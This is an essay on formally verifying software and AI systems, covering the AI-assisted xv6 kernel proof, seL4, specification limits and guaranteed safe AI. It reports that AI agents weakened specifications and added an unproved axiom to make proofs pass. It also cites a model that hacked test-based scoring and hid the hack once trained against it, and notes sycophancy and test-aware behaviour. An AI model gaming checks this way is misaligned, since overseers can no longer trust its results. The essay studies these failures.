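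The project uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text, and these did require changes. One kernel bug appeared only on hardware that follows the RISC-V standard. People had missed it because they had tested xv6 only on a simulator that starts in a different mode. Another was in the command that ends a process with a given number. xv6 gives unused entries in its process table the number 0, so a request to end process 0 marked the first unused entry, and the next process to use that entry died at once. This bug violated none of the kernel's invariants, but the researchers noticed it when they wrote down what the command was supposed to do.

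They also removed a debugging feature, stopped process numbers from overflowing, and made the kernel's printing function wait for its lock. The function had avoided locks so that students could still get messages out of a kernel they had broken.

Klein's forecast was therefore about right, if slightly early. His worry about finding problems too late did not apply, because the researchers could correct the official version of xv6. The owner of an already certified aircraft computer would have much less freedom to make changes. xv6 is also a favourable case because it is short and written to teach students how an operating system works. Agents may not be able to do the same for a kernel like Linux.

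### Six thousand prompts

The project took 102 days, including developing the underlying method. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, this is less than 0.6 person-years, or about a twentieth of the 11 person-years that went into the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ, and because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on an existing logic and an official model of RISC-V processors. But it is hard to explain a factor of twenty by these differences alone, since the seL4 figure already excludes the nine person-years spent on tools and libraries. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

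The agents still needed a lot of direction. The records contain 6,058 prompts, about 60 a day, though about 9% of the sessions are missing. The prompts total 160,091 words, about three times the length of the paper. Half of them had 13 words or fewer, such as a request to finish the proof of a particular function. In the long ones, the researchers told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

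Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but they were poor at finding abstractions. For the file system, they wrote every specification in terms of individual disk blocks. The specifications became so long that the agents could not finish. The researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file and a directory, and then the proofs succeeded.

On several large tasks, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame their own instructions, which they wrote before fully understanding each problem. They threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal. They needed three attempts for three parts of the proof, including recovery from power failures.

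Other failures were more worrying. One agent couldn't prove a function correct because the code contained a bug. It didn't notice the bug, and instead altered the kernel and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier, sometimes until they placed almost no requirements on the code. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear which files agents shouldn't change. Rocq can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, so the researchers could also check that no extra ones remained in the final result.

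Reviews by other agents sometimes replaced human direction. One agent had been revising its plan for part of the file system for about two days, and each revision created new problems. The researchers asked two more agents to criticise the plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent completed the proof in about two hours.

### Cheaper repairs and larger programs

AI agents have also made verified software easier to change. The xv6 theorem is about machine code, so even a small edit to the source can move functions to new addresses and break proofs throughout the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times. A typical update changed 2,822 lines of specifications and proofs, which took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts from the researchers. They doubt that human experts would have been willing to do this work.

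The longest update took 12.2 hours. It added a check to the C code, which changed a specification, and it also moved most of the kernel's functions and data. As with seL4, changes took little work when they left the specifications and invariants alone. Strengthening a specification was the slowest part of the project, because many other files depended on it and the agents tended to find problems one at a time, with each round taking about an hour.

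If proof work grows with the square of a program's length, making proofs twenty times cheaper would let people verify a program only about four and a half times as long on the same budget. Verifying a million-line program on the budget of the seL4 proof would require proofs to be about 13,000 times cheaper. However, nobody has shown that proofs written by agents follow the square law, and agents may also make it cheaper to divide a program into parts.

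Proof length has become even less informative. After finishing the work in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to translate everything into Lean, another proof assistant. The new version was half as long, and the computer checked it five times as fast. One of the researchers hardly noticed the switch, because he discussed the project with the agents at a level where the proof language didn't matter.

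The xv6 researchers' result is a single case that they reported themselves, though they have published the proofs so that others can check them. Trials on seL4, such as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, address a narrower problem because people had decided what to prove about seL4 years earlier. An AI system working on those proofs doesn't have to make the choices that took up so much of the xv6 researchers' attention.

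### Finding a proof and deciding what to prove

In the seL4 accounts, the abstract specification took four person-months and the two refinement proofs took 11 person-years, so the specification was about 3% of their combined effort. If the proofs had taken a twentieth of the effort, with the specification unchanged, its share would have been nearly 40%. As proofs take less effort, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work.

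AI-written proofs can help with some of these decisions. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure about a specification, they asked an agent to prove it anyway, expecting the proof to fail. They learned what they had overlooked by seeing where the proof got stuck. A human expert's time would usually be too valuable for this.

Rocq also catches many mistakes in the specifications of individual functions. If one function's specification guarantees less than another function relies on, the proof of the main theorem will fail. The researchers could therefore leave many of these specifications to the agents without checking each one carefully.

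The main theorem and the assumptions about the hardware have no such protection. The definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up 4,627 lines. About 1,600 describe what the console may show, and most of the others describe memory and devices. The official model of the processor adds 21,000 lines. Someone has to judge whether all these definitions are right, but can ignore the 1.27 million lines the agents wrote, except for any definitions among them.

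The researchers checked their hardware model by running 77 small test programs on a simulator, a real circuit board and a detailed simulation of another processor design. They found 35 discrepancies between the results and the model. For example, the model's disk always carried out requests in the order they arrived, while the simulated disk sometimes reordered them. After correcting the model, the researchers had to revise the disk driver's invariant and its proofs.

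No test revealed the most serious mistake in the main theorem. Late in the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich thought they had proved that files survive a power failure, and Rocq had accepted the proof. But the theorem assumed that the machine started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every failure, so it proved nothing about files that users had saved. An agent had recorded this in a long list of technical notes that neither researcher had read in full. They found out only because they asked an agent to put away the notes of all completed projects, and it replied that this one was not complete.

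## Which requirements can be written down

In the xv6 project, one proof about power failures was valid but proved the wrong theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could see the mistake because they knew exactly what they wanted, which was for a saved file to survive a restart. People often know what they want from a learned agent only to the extent that they would recognise it if they saw it, but a proof needs a requirement ψ in mathematical form.

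Some questions about such requirements can be answered without experiments. One imagined behaviour that satisfies a proposed formula for ψ but that nobody wants is enough to show that the formula is inadequate. Conceptual analysis can also reveal that a requirement depends on an undefined term. It can't show how often a flawed requirement would cause harm in practice, and failing to find a definition doesn't prove that none exists.

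### Specifications that designers could choose

Klein and colleagues report that seL4's abstract specification takes 4,900 lines in Isabelle, compared with 15,000 for the C code in the same notation. It describes how the kernel creates threads, passes messages, deletes capabilities and so on. The designers invented these operations, so they could decide what a thread in seL4 is. The specification doesn't have to cover recognising pedestrians or avoiding misleading people, as one for an AI system might.

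The designers could also revise the specification when it didn't fit the code. During the proof about the C code, they made 34 changes to the specifications to record limits of the implementation, such as the maximum size of address-space identifiers. Users can read about such a limit and work around it. A car maker whose software overlooks people in wheelchairs can't solve the problem by excluding them from the definition of a pedestrian.

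Another way to make a requirement precise is to refer to an existing program, as CompCert's theorem does. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), by Klein and others, describes a similar approach to seL4's fast path for messages. The researchers proved that the fast path does exactly what the ordinary message code does, rather than writing an abstract specification for it. This was enough because an optimisation should change only the speed. A company that shrinks a neural network to fit into a car could likewise require the small network to give the same answers as the large one. That requirement is exact, but the small network would have to copy all the large one's mistakes.

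The table compares the requirements behind four of the proofs. The last column gives an unwanted behaviour that would satisfy each of them.

| Proof | ψ in brief | Where its terms come from | Unwanted behaviour that satisfies ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, abstract specification | Every operation has one of the permitted results | The kernel's designers | Running the idle thread forever |
| CompCert | The compiled program does only what the source program allows | The C standard and processor manuals | Rejecting every program |
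| Airbus flight control | No run-time errors | The rules of C | Ignoring the pilot |
| ACAS X | No intruder enters the puck | Two distances in feet | Interrupting pilots constantly |

All four requirements are incomplete, but users of these systems would soon notice the behaviours in the last column. The proofs dealt with rare failures that testers might miss. Relying on users to notice the rest works less well for a system whose failures look like success.

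### A vacuum cleaner that meets its requirement

The robot vacuum cleaner that Russell and colleagues described in 2015 fails in this way. Suppose a room contains 10 units of dirt. Each minute, the robot can either collect one unit or empty its container onto the floor, and ψ requires it to collect as much dirt as possible in an hour.

- A robot that cleans the room and then stops collects 10 units.
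- A robot that empties its container whenever the floor is clean collects 10 units in ten minutes, spends a minute emptying the container, and starts again. It collects 55 units in the hour, and at the end half the dirt is on the floor.

No plan can do better than 55. A plan that empties the container five times or more leaves at most 55 minutes for collecting, and a plan that empties it four times or fewer collects at most five loads of 10. A proof assistant would therefore accept a proof that the second robot satisfies ψ, but nobody could prove that the first robot does.

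Russell and colleagues also noted that satisfying ψ may be undesirable only because φ is false. If the robot has no way to empty its container, it can collect at most 10 units, and doing so leaves the floor clean. Under that assumption, ψ is a good requirement. If an engineer adds a way to empty the container, ψ becomes a bad requirement even though it hasn't changed.

Asking for a clean floor instead rules out the cycle, but a robot could still keep the floor clean by locking the family out of the room. The designer can add a clause about doors, and another for the next trick, but can't tell from the list whether it is complete.

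AI developers have since met this problem in practice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a document from a conference with more than 100 participants, describes a system whose developers scored it by testing the programs it wrote. The system looked for weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developers trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. The document also reports that a chatbot trained to say things users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.

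### Why nobody can prove that a specification is right

As Russell and colleagues pointed out, there is no formal statement of what people want to check ψ against. If someone wrote one, it would need checking too, and so would any further statement written to check it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* makes this point about seL4, stating that formal proof can never fully show that the right system was built, because "the right system" is not a formal concept. Better proof tools don't help, because ψ has to be compared with something that exists only in people's minds.

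A further statement is still worth adding if it is easier to judge than the one before. Few people could read 4,900 lines of Isabelle and say whether they describe a secure kernel, but many more could judge the requirement that a program must not change data without permission, which is roughly what seL4's integrity theorem guarantees. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* treats such theorems as strong evidence that the kernel has at least some of the properties people want.

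One of these properties is availability, which means that a program can't deprive others of memory or processor time without permission. The researchers derived part of it from their proofs of integrity and confidentiality, because isolated programs can't take each other's resources. The part about time needed a separate analysis of how long the kernel's operations can take.

Even for ordinary software, Russell and colleagues report a common observation that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

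### Requirements that exist only as examples

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examines an automatic emergency brake. A camera films the road, a neural network picks out vehicles and pedestrians, and a controller brakes when a collision is near. To specify the network in the traditional way, someone would have to define each type of road user formally, which the paper calls extremely difficult, if not impossible.

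A hand-written recognition program would need the same definition, so the difficulty doesn't come from machine learning. A perfect definition in words wouldn't be enough either. Even if a lawyer had settled whether "pedestrian" covers a man pushing a bicycle, a child in a pram, or a mannequin being carried across the road, a theorem about the network would still need the definition in terms of pixel brightness.

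Developers usually provide labelled examples instead, and these are often the only specification of correct behaviour. Let x₁, …, xₙ be images, y₁, …, yₙ the labels that people have given them, and f the function that the network computes. Taken literally, the data require that

f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

This ψ is precise, and a developer can check it by running the network n times. But it places no requirement on any other image. A camera with 1,000 × 600 pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours can produce 256^1,800,000 different images, which is a number with more than 4.3 million digits. A program that stored the n labels and output "no pedestrian" for every other image would satisfy ψ, but a car relying on it would hit pedestrians. If one of the labels is wrong, a program must repeat the mistake to satisfy ψ.

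Developers want the network to label new images as a careful person would, and the training examples only illustrate this requirement. They can test the network on labelled images held back from training, but such tests have the same limits that proofs were meant to overcome.

In the second version of the paper, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) suggest specification mining, in which a program infers a likely specification from examples. For instance, it might infer from recordings of good drivers that they stay at least two seconds behind the car in front. People can read such a rule and object to it, which they can't do with a million images. But the rule is a guess about what the examples have in common, and if all the recorded drivers exceeded the speed limit, the program might infer that cars should do so too. Seshia and colleagues recommend the method for testing learned components,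 where they think an inexact specification could be enough.

Another difficulty is that behaviour either meets a traditional specification or doesn't, whereas machine-learning researchers usually express their aims as scores. A car passenger wants to arrive soon, safely and without sudden braking, and will accept a little less of one for more of another. One proposal is to use logics that also measure how well a behaviour meets a requirement. If a car must always stay at least 2 metres from other objects, and d(t) is its distance from the nearest one at time t, the measure could be the smallest value of d(t) − 2 during the journey. A positive result means the car met the requirement, and a result of 0.1 means it came within 10 centimetres of failing. The measure doesn't determine how much of this margin is worth giving up to arrive sooner.

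### Specifying the whole car instead

Seshia and colleagues have a more radical answer to the problem of defining a pedestrian: "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem!" They propose writing a specification for the whole car instead of the network. For example, the car must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This requirement doesn't mention pedestrians or any machine-learning component.

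It also lets us work out precisely what the rest of the car needs from the network, without defining a pedestrian. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and has to stop at least 2 metres short of the object. If we ignore delays, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 27 metres away. If the controller brakes when the reported distance falls to 30 metres, the car meets the requirement as long as the reported distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 3 metres.

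However, the condition involves more than the network's input pixels and its output, because it compares the output with the true distance, which is a fact about the road. Proving it would require a mathematical description of how roads produce images.

The requirement on the whole car is also cruder than what people want. A plastic bag is an object, so the car would have to brake for it. Two metres is too much when passing parked cars in a narrow street and too little when passing a child at speed. A designer who wants different distances for different objects has to define the objects after all. A car that never moves would also satisfy the requirement, because it applies only while the car is moving.

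*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* points out that verifying an AI system one component at a time requires a specification for each component. If nobody can completely specify the perception component, researchers need ways to combine partial specifications, and the paper says these methods still have to be developed.

### Requirements that do not mention harm

The strongest reply is that many valuable requirements don't involve anything as hard to specify as pedestrians or human values. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling very advanced AI. But they write that there are easier problems with clear specifications to tackle before worrying about how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct", such as keeping intruders out of computers, preventing theft from blockchains (shared ledgers for digital currencies),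 protecting private data, and securing critical infrastructure.

Their first example is that nobody should be able to gain access to a computer without valid credentials. One way to make this precise is to give each account a secret key and require that the computer open a session for account a only after receiving a request validly signed with a's key. The computer can check a signature by arithmetic. Although the requirement isn't defined in terms of harm, it could prevent a great deal of it, for example by stopping criminals from stealing a powerful AI model. It is also the same sort of requirement as those researchers have proved about seL4, because the system's designers define the terms "account", "session" and "signature".

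Proofs can be useful in this way even if nobody ever writes a formula for human values. For example, people could let an untrusted AI system affect the world only by supplying small programs, each with a proof that it meets a specification written by people. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a complete specification has two parts:

- Each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
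- The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

The second part is needed because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first. Together, the two parts allow only one correct output for each input, so the motives of whoever wrote the program can't affect the output, though they could affect the running time, which the specification doesn't cover. Programs that send messages or operate machines are much harder to specify, because what matters is what happens after they act.

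Tegmark and Omohundro also propose much more ambitious requirements. They want machines that make DNA to run only with a proof of safety, and they suggest that someone who wants an AI never to lie, escape or invent biological weapons should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. They would have humans write the specifications, with help from AI. In 2023 they described producing the code and the proofs as the two really hard steps, but this has been less clear since the xv6 project.

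### From a property to reality

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects to such claims although he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a broader portfolio. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that break a stated property. In his talk he distinguishes four levels:

- properties, which are the things that should always or never be true;
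- the specification, which describes what the system does;
- the implementation, which does it;
- reality, which is what people care about.

He considers the gap between each level and the next a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method. In a company's payroll system, for example, the property is that only the payroll staff can read salaries, the specification is the rule about signatures, and the implementation is the code that checks them. In reality, one of the staff may lose her key, and whoever finds it could then read the salaries even if the code is correct.

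Proofs can close two of these gaps. The seL4 team's refinement proof connected the implementation with the specification, and its integrity proof connected the specification with a property. No proof about the payroll system can show that the person using a key is its owner. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. During that time, a theorem that nobody could launch a missile without entering the code would have been true.

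Hatfield-Dodds directs his sharpest criticism at the proposal about DNA. To prove that a sequence is safe for humans, researchers would have to know what it would do in a human body, and he points out that biologists don't yet know what much of human genetic material does. He describes the proposal as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A much weaker requirement, that the machine must refuse any sequence on a list of known dangers, is easy to write. Proving that the machine's software meets this requirement is possible and would be useful, but the machine could still accept a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

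Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore very strong against requirements such as "safe for humans" and fairly weak against requirements such as "no session without a valid signature". It doesn't show that partial specifications are useless, and he broadly supports using AI to write verified software. But he says this can't replace work on the safety of AI systems, because he expects machine learning to remain better than explicit programs at some tasks. People would still have to deal with the risks of the systems used for those tasks.

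People still disagree about how much of the danger from AI would be removed by the requirements that can be written down. They would remove a lot if most of the danger came from stolen models and insecure computers, but little if most of it came from systems that give bad advice or pursue the wrong goals through channels they are allowed to use. Analyzing the requirements can't settle this, because the answer depends on which failures will occur.

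### Sorting the requirements on an agent

For AI systems, *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021) adds fairness, accountability, explainability and other properties to those traditionally expected of software, such as reliability and security. Whether anyone can write down such a requirement depends more on what it refers to than on its name.

| What ψ refers to | Example | Closest milestone |
|---|---|---|
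| Only the agent's inputs and outputs | A lending program makes the same decision if only the applicant's sex changes | seL4 |
| The state of the world | A moving car stays at least 2 metres from every object | ACAS X |
| Human judgement | A financial adviser never misleads a client | None |

The requirement on the lending program can be written in one line as f(x, man) = f(x, woman) for every x, where x is everything else in the application. It has the same form as seL4's confidentiality theorem, with the applicant's sex in place of the secret, because in both cases changing one input must not affect what an observer sees. The requirement's meaning is clear, though proving it about a large network may be very hard. It covers only part of what people mean by fairness. A program that rejected everyone who had taken a year off to care for a baby would satisfy it, but most of the people rejected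 would be women.

The requirement on the car is also precise, but it concerns positions on a road, so a proof needs a model of the world the car moves in. ACAS X had a requirement of this kind and a simple model of two aircraft. seL4 needed a model only of the computer it ran on.

The requirement that the adviser not mislead clients is different because even a complete record of the facts would not make it precise. Suppose a client asks whether a fund has ever lost money. The adviser replies that it has made a profit in each of the past three years, but omits that it lost half its value the year before. The answer would pass a check for accuracy and still mislead the client. To define "misleads", someone would have to describe what the client will conclude from the answer and which false conclusions matter to her. If the developers instead ask people to rate answers, they get a requirement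 defined by examples, and an adviser may earn high ratings by flattering people.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions assistance games, which avoid writing the goal down. In an assistance game, the system doesn't know what its user wants and has to infer it from what she says and does. Researchers can describe such a game mathematically, but a proof that the system will serve her well needs an assumption about how her behaviour reflects her wishes, so someone has to model the user as well as the rest of the world.

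Designers can sometimes replace a requirement that depends on judgement with one about inputs. The company whose agent pays suppliers, for example, can require that it pay only invoices that two named employees have signed. The employees then make the judgement, and software checks for their signatures. The agent becomes slower and less useful, since someone has to look at each invoice. A proof would guarantee that both employees had signed, but not that either had read the invoice.

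## Which environments can be bounded

The other half of a verification theorem is the assumption φ about the system's surroundings. Russell and colleagues saw these surroundings as the most salient difference between AI systems and ordinary software, which runs on a known machine. But seL4 was verified without a fully predictable environment. Much of a kernel's environment consists of other people's programs, and the seL4 proof holds whatever those programs do, even if they attack the kernel.

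### Programs that may do anything

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) models a machine on which the kernel and user programs take turns running. The kernel follows its specification, while a program may make any change to anything it has access to. The theorem therefore covers all programs, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious".

The proof stays manageable even though programs can behave in any way, because they can reach the kernel only through a defined interface. Suppose a program asks the kernel to use a capability and identifies it by a 32-bit number, which can take any of 4,294,967,296 values. The kernel looks up the number and either finds a capability that permits the request or returns an error. The prover has to consider only these two cases, whether the program chose the number by mistake or as part of a planned attack.

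Klein wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the theorem deliberately leaves the behaviour of user programs unspecified, so that it applies to all programs, "known and unknown". If the researchers had modelled particular programs, the theorem would have covered only those. The specification does restrict the kernel, defining in detail what it may do to a program's memory and registers.

φ is not empty, however. In a second message, Klein explained that the model rules out two things: a program can't change state that only the kernel may access, and it can't change memory that the processor hasn't made available to it. The hardware has to enforce both limits. Klein's example of hardware that falls short is Meltdown, a processor flaw that in effect let programs read more memory than the official description of the processor allows.

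The researchers also needed a more detailed φ when they made ψ stronger. For functional correctness, they could simply assume that a program may change any user-accessible memory. For confidentiality, Klein and his co-authors had to model exactly which memory each program can access while it runs, though the program could still do anything within that memory.

An environment can be very hostile and still be bounded, provided that its interface with the system is bounded and the requirement concerns what happens on the system's side of that interface. For example, seL4's theorem guarantees how the kernel responds to a request, but not that the requesting program will do anything useful.

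### A robot that needs three metres

Requirements on robots usually concern the outside world. Suppose a delivery robot drives down a corridor at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react to an obstacle, and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

1. While it reacts, it travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre.
2. While it brakes, it travels 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres.
3. It therefore needs 3 metres to stop.

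If ψ is that the robot never hits an obstacle, φ must include the assumption that obstacles stand still and first appear at least 3 metres away. If a box falls off a shelf 2 metres ahead, φ is false and the theorem doesn't apply. The robot has 1 metre left when it starts to brake, and it hits the box at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1) ≈ 1.4 metres per second.

The seL4 proof avoids such gaps by allowing the environment to do almost anything. That doesn't work for the robot. If φ lets obstacles appear anywhere, one may appear 10 centimetres ahead of a robot that takes 2.5 seconds to stop, so only a robot that never moves satisfies ψ. A kernel doesn't have this problem because it can refuse a bad request immediately.

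*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* describes the same problem for cars. In the traditional successes of formal verification, the interface between system and environment was well defined, and researchers could safely use a model of the environment that allowed more behaviour than could occur. For a car in rush-hour traffic, such a model is likely to produce too many false alarms for the verification to be useful. It may even be impossible to list all the variables that a model of the traffic would need.

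Designers can weaken φ if they accept a lower speed or a weaker guarantee. A robot that drives at 1.56 metres per second can stop within 2 metres, so it would not have hit the box. Designers can also keep the speed and prove less, for instance that the robot never hits anything at more than 1.5 metres per second if obstacles appear at least 2 metres away.

They can also make φ true by changing the surroundings, by removing the shelves or fencing off the corridor. Railways have long done something similar with signalling rules that keep two trains off the same track (Bloomfield and Rushby 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). Changing the surroundings works best for machines that stay in places their owners control.

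People in the corridor make φ more demanding. Someone walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers 2.5 metres while it stops, so the robot has to detect her 5.5 metres away. Even then, she can walk into it after it has stopped. The robot's designers can't guarantee that this won't happen, but they could require instead that the robot is never moving when it touches someone. This ψ is closer to seL4's because it concerns the robot's own motion. The proof still needs a limit on how fast people walk, whereas seL4's proof needs no limit on how clever an attacker is.

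### Proofs about what an agent believes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, worked out the option that Russell and colleagues mentioned in 2015, of leaving the outside world out of the theorem. (This is Michael Fisher, not Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS.) They write the usual safety requirement as □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". They replace it with

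□B¬bad,

where B means "the agent believes that". The new requirement is that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

Their agents have explicit beliefs and goals, and hand-written plans for acting on them. A model checker, which is a program that explores every possible run of a system, tries all the combinations of beliefs that the sensors could produce. Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a robot with two rules:

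- If you believe there is an obstacle, stop.
- If you believe there is a path, follow it.

There are only four cases to check, since each belief is either present or absent. If the programmer has given the second rule priority, the check fails when the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because the robot follows the path instead of stopping. Dennis describes such wrong priorities as typical of the errors the method finds.

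The beliefs, like the requests that programs make to seL4, form a small interface, and the proof covers everything that can arrive through it. Dennis and colleagues think the method is particularly useful for showing that an agent will make the same decisions as a human operator with the same information.

The obvious weakness is that the robot's beliefs can be false. If the obstacle 2 metres ahead is a glass door that the camera doesn't detect, the robot believes the way is clear and drives into the door, and the theorem is still true. Dennis and colleagues discuss a requirement that if a rescue robot believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually either believe she is free or intend to free her. A robot that wrongly concludes she is free can meet this requirement and still leave her in the rubble. They say that their guarantees concern a system's decisions and not its external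 effects. Michael Fisher likewise says in slides from a talk that this kind of verification covers what a system tries to do.

Researchers can partly close this gap by adding proofs about the other components. Dennis describes groups of cars that follow each other closely behind a human driver. Researchers can prove that the software in the front car never lets another car join unless it believes there is space, but this doesn't show that the space exists. They therefore combined a simplified model of the software with models of the vehicles and their communication. The resulting timing guarantees depend on assumptions about how long it takes to move a car and deliver a message.

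Learned agents present a further difficulty, because proving something about an agent's beliefs requires knowing where the system stores them. In Dennis's systems, beliefs are entries in a list that the model checker can read. Machine learning may well supply some of them, for example through an image classifier, but the classifier is outside the proof. If a single network turns camera images into steering commands, there may be no such list. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. They point out that verifying this would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model.

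### Probabilities in place of certainties

Another response is to admit that φ will sometimes be false and prove that failures are rare. This requires a world model that assigns probabilities to events.

*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) applies this idea to a restricted kind of agent. It shows that the agent's decision-making can be modelled as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. Engineers can then use PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to analyse the agent during design. The result assumes that the outcomes of the agent's actions and the events it senses are independent of each other.

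The chance that two sensors fail together can depend heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose a robot has a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses one obstacle in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million times. But if one obstacle in ten thousand is a glass door, which neither sensor can detect, both miss the same obstacle at least once in ten thousand times, which is at least a hundred times as often as the calculation predicts. Each sensor still misses one obstacle in a thousand, so testing the sensors separately would not reveal the mistake.

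Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia, propose a much more general approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

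"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have checked in full rank higher, followed by models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. seL4's treatment of user programs comes close to this level, but its treatment of hardware does not.

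World models will contain mistakes, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula to account for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, then it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and the model is wrong at most once in a million steps. A day has 864,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a day is only about 42%. The robot may do far better, since many errors in the model would be harmless, but the proof doesn't show this. A 99% guarantee for a day would require evidence that the model is wrong at most about once in 86 million steps.

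The critics' main objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can represent its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. Second, every other way of making AI safe also relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI system is powerful enough to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

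Writing assumptions down is worthwhile, but it doesn't make them true or the resulting guarantee strong. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker than it looks. To carry out a plan, a system only has to predict what will happen along the path it has chosen, perhaps because that path is easy to predict. A safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's own model might also be a large network that no one can check, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the safety of critical computer systems, call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

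Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both accurate and easy to understand, and suggest specifying a set of things people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever of these people do. The seL4 proof treats user programs this way. If the set for a robot includes people jumping out from behind a door, then again only a parked robot is safe, but if the set leaves this out, it will sometimes be wrong.

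### Why the future has to resemble the tests

The probabilities in a world model usually come from past observations, as do the guarantees of statistical learning theory. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 trips without a collision. Engineers might apply the same rule as for random software tests and conclude with 95% confidence that its collision rate is below about 0.03%.

That rule assumes that every trip is a separate draw from one fixed mixture of situations, so its conclusion applies only to future trips drawn from that mixture. Suppose the robot hits half of all children who run across its path, but no children came to the office building during the tests. The company then invites families in for the summer, and a child runs across the robot's path on one trip in twenty. The collision rate rises to 2.5%, more than eighty times the bound, which was calculated correctly but applied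 only to the earlier mixture.

Moving the robot to a new building would have the same effect, and so might a system's own success. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles driven before that change would then be weak evidence about safety after it. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI itself to create many unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift. An AI system might also recognise features that occur only in tests and behave differently when it finds them.

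A proof that covers every permitted input doesn't have this weakness, because it holds however often each input occurs.

### Checking φ while the system runs

Assumptions about the environment can reduce the work of verification, and a system can also check them as it runs. Dennis reports an experiment with an intelligent cruise control whose decisions depend on four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. This gives 16 possible combinations each time the car acts. Checking one requirement for all of them took the model checker 32 minutes and 4,906 states. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which cut the check to about 8 minutes and 1,677 states.

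A single description of these assumptions was used both for the proof and to generate a monitor that checks them on the road. The test of the monitor used a version of the program without the part that overrode drivers who accelerated when it was unsafe. This version still met the requirement under the assumptions, but not without them. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly detected that she had broken an assumption.

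*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* suggests choosing the assumptions with such monitoring in mind. Ideally they would be as weak as possible, but designers may have to accept stronger ones that a system can check quickly and explain to a human operator. According to the paper, the method has worked in simple cases but needs more research to become practical.

The delivery robot's monitor should measure how far ahead the robot can see. An alarm triggered when an obstacle appears less than 3 metres away would come too late for the robot to stop. If a corner blocks the view beyond 2 metres, the robot slows to 1.56 metres per second before it gets any closer. The proof then no longer has to assume that nothing is hidden round the corner, but it still assumes that the sensors detect whatever is in view and that nothing falls into the space they have just found empty.

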